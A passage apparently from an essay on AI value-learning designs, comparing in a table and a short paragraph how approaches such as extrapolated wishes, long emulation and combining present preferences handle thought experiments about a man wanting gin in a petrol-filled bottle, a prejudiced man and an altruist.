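| Overlap of present and extrapolated wishes | The AI gives him gin | The AI neither supports his prejudice nor changes it | If the extrapolated self is an egoist, the AI does very little |
| Emulation with unlimited time | Soon finds out about the petrol | Depends on whom he chooses to consult | Can avoid the novel, but might meet a similar argument |
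| Combining present preferences | His wish for gin outweighs his wish for what is in the bottle | Changes only if his other preferences count against the prejudice | Remains an altruist unless her meta-preferences favour egoism |

All five designs handle the petrol case well. The prejudiced man is harder to help without putting the altruist at risk. A parliament or a long simulation might give him the experience that would change his mind, but either could also expose her to the novel. Replacing beliefs protects her but doesn't change him. Combining present preferences could treat them differently if he already had some wish to be fairer, because the AI could then give that wish more weight without sending a simulated version of him to the island.
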